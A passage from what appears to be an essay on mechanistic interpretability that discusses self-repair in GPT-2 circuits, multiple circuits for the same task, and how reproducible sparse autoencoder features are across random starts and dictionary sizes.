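Wang and colleagues expected the network to fail when they removed all the name movers at once, but the gap fell by only 5%. Heads that had not been copying "Mary" to the output began to do so, and the researchers identified eight of these "backup name movers". They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

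The measured effect of an ablation is therefore the component's own contribution minus whatever the rest of the network makes up:

measured drop = contribution − compensation

If the name movers contribute 3.0 to the gap and the backup heads supply 2.8 when the name movers are removed, the gap drops by only 0.2. Removing a component that contributes 0.2 and has no backup would cause the same drop. Removing the backup heads from the intact network would make little difference, but removing them after the name movers would make a large one. Neither kind of head has a single effect size, because the effect depends on which other components are working. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varies between prompts, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a constant.

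Researchers can measure a head's direct contribution while holding other heads at their original values, or remove several components together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample them, and they saw no clear reason for grouping the heads in most of the sets that exposed the largest gap in their account.

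### Several circuits for one behaviour

Self-repair suggests that a network has a main mechanism and backups, but other work questions whether there is a main mechanism at all. In the smallest example, from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could list and test every possible circuit. Many different circuits computed the function perfectly on their own, and each allowed several interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms had perfect matches in several places in the network.

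For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 over the four possible inputs. A researcher who counts everything above 0.5 as "true" will say that it computes "or", while one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will say that it computes "and". Knowing the exact activations doesn't settle which reading is right, and both may be correct, because both functions can be read from the unit's value. The two accounts conflict only if each is presented as the whole explanation.

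In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in GPT-2, a much larger network than the six-unit one. They searched for a circuit that performs the name task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. In eight other standard tests, the overlap between two such circuits ranged from 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has many mechanisms for a task, all present in normal operation, and that none of them is *the* mechanism.

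Their own numbers suggest a more cautious reading. The circuits come from about 32,500 possible edges, so two random sets of this size would share about 46 edges, while these two share 96. Across 20 searches without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, where chance would predict none. So the searches do agree on a very small set of edges. It is also doubtful that the two circuits are independent. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, yet the remaining network picks the right name only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the researchers also switch off edges that interfere with it. In that case, its success doesn't show that the network uses it that way in an ordinary run.

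Chen and colleagues then reduced the shared edges to three, which gave the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full network left accuracy at about 99.9%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who tested edges one at a time would have called all three unimportant. The three edges run through a head at position 10.7, where Wang and colleagues had found a head that worked against the right name in the intact network. If it is the same head, its role depends on the rest of the network, and neither experiment alone is enough to determine that role.

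Searches on the whole task found no good circuit without these three edges, but searches on each order of the names separately did. This fits the evidence on templates, since more circuits can perform a narrower task.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the network. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the network's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. They suspect that some of the extra shared edges have nothing to do with choosing names. Still, part of the apparent freedom to choose among circuits comes from requiring them to reproduce very little.

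*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of circuit discovery that fits this evidence. It argues that ablating a circuit shows how that ablation affects the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. The evidence supports a set of hypotheses that the experiments so far cannot distinguish. The paper compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

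### Which description recurs

Lists of edges change with the sample, the settings and the template, and different sets of edges can do the same job. Heads recur somewhat more consistently. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used another method on the name task and reported "significant but not perfect agreement" with Wang and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods used averages from the same kind of three-name sentence, so they may share a fault.

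The algorithm a circuit uses may recur more reliably than its particular heads. As evidence, Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Curt Tigges and colleagues and by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which covers changes in task, training and network size. Other comparisons fit this pattern less neatly. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to either name. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Mamba, a language model with a different design, solves the name task by shifting names one position forward and doing the key operations in a single layer.

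Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "Find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other" comes close to restating the task, so almost any network that succeeds will seem to fit it. A rival rule, "find who is giving and output the other person", gives the same answers on all ordinary prompts, so telling the two rules apart requires unusual prompts on which they differ.

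*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) includes an example in which John and Mary go to the store, two remarks about Mary follow, and then John gives a drink to someone. Mary's name now occurs three times and John's twice. A network that suppresses the name it has seen most often should answer "John", while one that tracks the giver should answer "Mary". When both names occur twice, a rule based only on repetition should be wrong about half the time, and a rule based on the giver should almost never be wrong. Wang and colleagues' figure of 23.4% falls between the two, which already suggests that GPT-2 small follows neither rule strictly.

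To decide whether an algorithm recurs, researchers could describe it in enough detail to predict errors like these and how patching a particular step should affect later heads. They would fit it to one group of templates in one network, then test it on new templates and in separately trained networks, using at least two kinds of ablation. If the predictions held, even with different edges each time, the algorithm would be a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense. If every template needed its own rule, only the behaviour would be a phenomenon.

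## Does one set of activations settle which features there are?

Circuits vary when researchers change the prompts, the patch or the score. Features can vary even when two sparse autoencoders have identical settings and train on identical activations, because starting from different random numbers can be enough to produce quite different dictionaries.

Woodward would treat different dictionaries learned from the same activations as imperfect estimates of one set of features, or else as answers to different questions, while McAllister would say there need not be a single set for them to estimate. To judge between these views, we need to know what an autoencoder is trained to optimise.

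### What training optimises

An autoencoder rebuilds an activation list h as Dz, where each column of D is a direction of length 1 and the strengths in z are never negative. In the standard version, training looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activation lists:

loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and Dz. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in return for a sparser description. Suppose one description has an error of 0.5 and strengths that add up to 4, and another has an error of 0.2 and strengths that add up to 8. The first has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.9 against 1.0), but the second does when λ = 0.05 (0.6 against 0.7). The directions need a fixed length because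 training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the error, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

The researcher chooses the number of directions and the value of λ or k, and these choices are neither true nor false, just as a microscope's magnification is neither true nor false. The formula also relies on two empirical assumptions: that activations are sums of directions, and that only a few of those directions are active at once. Woodward can accept these assumptions if they are at least nearly true. The choices are more of a problem for him, because they might determine which features the researcher finds.

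The loss has many local minima, and the random start affects which one training ends near. A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change would improve, though very different weights might do as well or better.

### The same activations from different starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 directions each on one MLP of a small Pythia model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Because the order of directions within an autoencoder is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired the directions one-to-one across the two autoencoders, making the average cosine between partners as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.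 Only 42% of the features were shared. With 131,072 directions on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

With nine autoencoders instead of two, about 35% of the features in each one still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features looked sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature matched to it in the second autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have known to look for the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the network uses.

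Their comparison shows how much two dictionaries overlap, but not whether some features are much more reliable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions and 64 of them active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a matching direction, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features, which they call stable, had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5%.

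Stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. The descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Gerasimov and colleagues then removed some features from the reconstruction and measured the damage to the network's predictions. Removing unstable features did much less harm than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, where descriptions of single directions can still score highly. Far fewer features were stable there, so checking for recurrence across runs exposed a failure that the descriptions did not.

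Stability also depends on the design of the autoencoder. These are some of their results for the same layer and dictionary size, where JumpReLU is a design that sets a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold:

| Design | Active directions | Variation reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
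| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

With about 60 directions active, the standard design has the most reproducible features but rebuilds the activations least accurately. A researcher can get considerable agreement between runs by choosing this design, but the agreement alone does not show that the features are the right ones, because a method can produce the same error in every run.

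### Features that vary within a subspace that recurs

We can locate any place on a map by its distance north and east of a landmark, or by its distance north-east and north-west of it. The two pairs of axes share no direction but describe the same flat surface. If that surface lay inside a larger space, it would be a two-dimensional subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar among the unstable features. Their directions do not match across runs, but they are concentrated in much the same subspace. The main axes of the unstable directions in one run also accounted well for the unstable directions in the other runs.

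To test whether a shared subspace could cause this instability, they made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run but the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. Even so, the space spanned by the directions learned for the 20 was much more similar across runs than chance would explain. An autoencoder can therefore locate a plane reliably without finding the same directions in it each time.

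Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The subspace in GPT-2 also has far more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, the unstable directions effectively fill roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions (59–65%), so knowing that a feature lies in that subspace tells us rather little about it.

Hu and colleagues think the stable thing here may lie at a different level from the one the researcher started with. This fits Bogen and Woodward's account quite well. If the subspace recurs and the directions do not, the subspace is the better candidate for a phenomenon, just as the plane containing the days of the week would be a better finding than seven separate directions.

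### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Researchers have hoped a large enough dictionary would contain a network's canonical features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define a canonical set as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members do not divide into further features. They tested the last two properties on GPT-2, using eight autoencoders that ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions.

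The researchers tested completeness by adding directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding a direction tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its cosine with everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so such directions carried new information. Adding a direction with a close counterpart tended to increase the error, because the sum then included the same information twice. Of the 1,536 directions in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it.

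To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,304 directions and expressed each original direction as a sum of about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions with labels such as science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the sums reproduced only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they left out a large part of what those directions contain.

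They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should pick whatever size suits the task. This closely matches McAllister's view. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, question whether features change so much with size. They assume that every activation list is an exact sum of a few directions from one fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold the whole set will still recover the most common directions. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features and add rarer ones. If this is right, dictionary size, like the sensitivity of an instrument, affects how many features a researcher finds but not which features exist.

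They tested this by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a match at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older way to find the main directions in data, the median shared was 1%.

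The theory also predicts that a broad feature which splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows should eventually return. A feature for text beginning with "a" became less accurate at medium dictionary sizes and more accurate again at large ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active directions as the largest, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active directions, in which case researchers can correct it and need not choose between equally good answers. The experiments used embedding models, so the result may not carry over to the middle layers of models that generate text.

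### How much disagreement better training removes

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that features can be consistent. They measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between paired features and reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a small Pythia model.

Song and colleagues' average of 0.80 is less at odds with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems. Nearly a third of the features could fail the test of 0.7 without lowering the average below 0.80, for example if 70% had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 30% had 0.45. Song and colleagues also used half as many directions as Paulo and Belrose, who found that smaller dictionaries agree more. They also tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the most consistent features, so 0.80 is closer to the best result than to a typical one.

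Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ones, while Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' experiment, many of the standard autoencoder's directions were almost never active, which lowered its average consistency, so the results may conflict because the groups trained the standard autoencoder differently.

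Some disagreement is clearly error in Woodward's sense, since it shrinks as data accumulate. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller amounts, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error would have stopped training long before the features stabilized.

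More data do not remove all the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Whatever causes this remainder does not average out with more data, just as the delay in noticing that the lead has melted does not average out over repeated readings.

### Two dictionaries for the same coloured shapes

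Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of dictionary size with an example that also shows when two feature sets conflict. Suppose a network represents objects that are red, green or blue and are circles, squares or triangles. Each colour and each shape has its own direction, of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The activation list for a blue square is

h = blue + square

One dictionary has six directions, one for each of the three colours and three shapes. It describes the blue square with two active directions, each with a strength of 1. Another dictionary has nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape. It describes the blue square with one active direction, (blue + square)/√2, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1. Both dictionaries reproduce all nine activation lists exactly. The penalty is 2λ for the first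 dictionary and 1.41λ for the second, so training will favour the combinations if the dictionary has enough directions for them.

On Woodward's account, investigators may add different assumptions to the same data and reach different conclusions, but if all the assumptions are true, the conclusions can't contradict each other. Each of these activation lists is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and each also lies along one of nine directions. Those two claims are consistent, but "the network has exactly six features" and "the network has exactly nine features" contradict each other unless the two researchers mean different things by "feature". Neither follows from the activations without a rule for counting features, such as using the fewest directions in total or the fewest active at once, and McAllister is right that somebody has to choose that rule.

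The researcher can still get evidence from new inputs. Suppose she shows the network a patch of blue with no shape, and the activation list is just the blue direction. The dictionary of six reproduces it exactly. The dictionary of nine can't, because every direction in it contains as much shape as colour. Its closest approximation mixes the blue circle, blue square and blue triangle directions, which leaves an error of a quarter of the activation list's squared length. So although the two dictionaries were equally good on the original inputs, the claim that the nine directions are enough for everything the network represents is false. If the bare patch had instead produced a direction unrelated to any of the six, the dictionary of six would have failed.

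According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### What it takes to identify a feature

A feature is identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only one answer, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of the directions. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can recover hidden variables from observations alone, without assumptions about their structure. Autoencoders rely on the assumption of sparsity, and Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that says when this is enough. Each activation list must be an exact sum of at most k directions. Different strengths must always give different sums, so that if z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries,

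Dz = Dz′ only if z = z′

A dictionary with directions for blue, square and blue square would break this condition for k = 2, because it could describe a blue square with one active direction or with two.

The data must also include enough combinations of features. The theorem uses k × C(m, k)² activation lists, where m is the number of directions and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 directions with 3 active, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 lists in an experiment of this size, and the TopK autoencoder still recovered the planted directions with an average cosine of 0.97, so fewer lists than the theorem uses can be enough. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, the formula gives a number with 363 digits. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that an autoencoder of realistic size finds the right features, though it doesn't show that such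 an autoencoder fails.

It also assumes that the researcher has the right number of directions. Song and colleagues planted 80 directions in artificial data and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. The dictionaries recovered the planted directions well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other only at 0.77, because each run filled its 80 extra entries differently. So runs can disagree even when each has found the true features.

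The theorem by Peng and colleagues covers rival dictionaries of other sizes. If a network's activations are exact sums of at most K directions, no rival that reproduces them all can do so with fewer active directions, and a rival with fewer directions in total must sometimes have at least twice as many active. The theorem requires every combination of K directions to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes don't meet this requirement because their strengths never vary, so the dictionary of nine can reproduce them with one active direction instead of two.

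Broad and narrow features cause a further problem, because the broad one is active whenever the narrow one is. Suppose a text about a dog has the activation list

3 × animal + 2 × dog = 5 × animal + 2 × (dog − animal)

Both descriptions have one feature for animals and one for dogs, and each feature is active on exactly the same texts in both, but the direction for dogs differs. Peng and colleagues show that large enough dictionaries should still recover when each feature is active. A researcher could then label a feature correctly without knowing its direction, which matters if she wants to patch along it.

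### What would favour each side

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will end up with the same features if both minimise the same loss, have enough data and come close to the best possible solution, and if that solution is unique. They have to assume that it is unique. When two runs disagree, the cause may be too little data or poor training, which Woodward would call error. The disagreement supports McAllister only if it arises because there is no unique best solution.

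Woodward's view gains support if dictionaries differ less as researchers add data, improve training and allow enough active directions, and the remaining features also appear with other designs and other texts. Where two dictionaries still differ, some new input or intervention should favour one of them, as the bare patch of blue did. McAllister's view gains support if equally accurate and equally sparse dictionaries still differ after all this, and each predicts equally well how the network responds to new inputs and to changes along that dictionary's directions.

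The evidence so far favours Woodward's view for common features, many of which reappear in nearly every run and at every larger dictionary size, but it is closer to McAllister's view for rare ones. In Song and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Even for common features, nearly all this evidence comes from autoencoders, which are all built on the assumption that features are directions.

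Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many features recur across random starts when they evaluate an autoencoder. A researcher who finds a direction for something rare, such as deception, in one dictionary should train several more before she relies on it. If only a subspace recurs, she should patch the whole subspace and make her claim about it.
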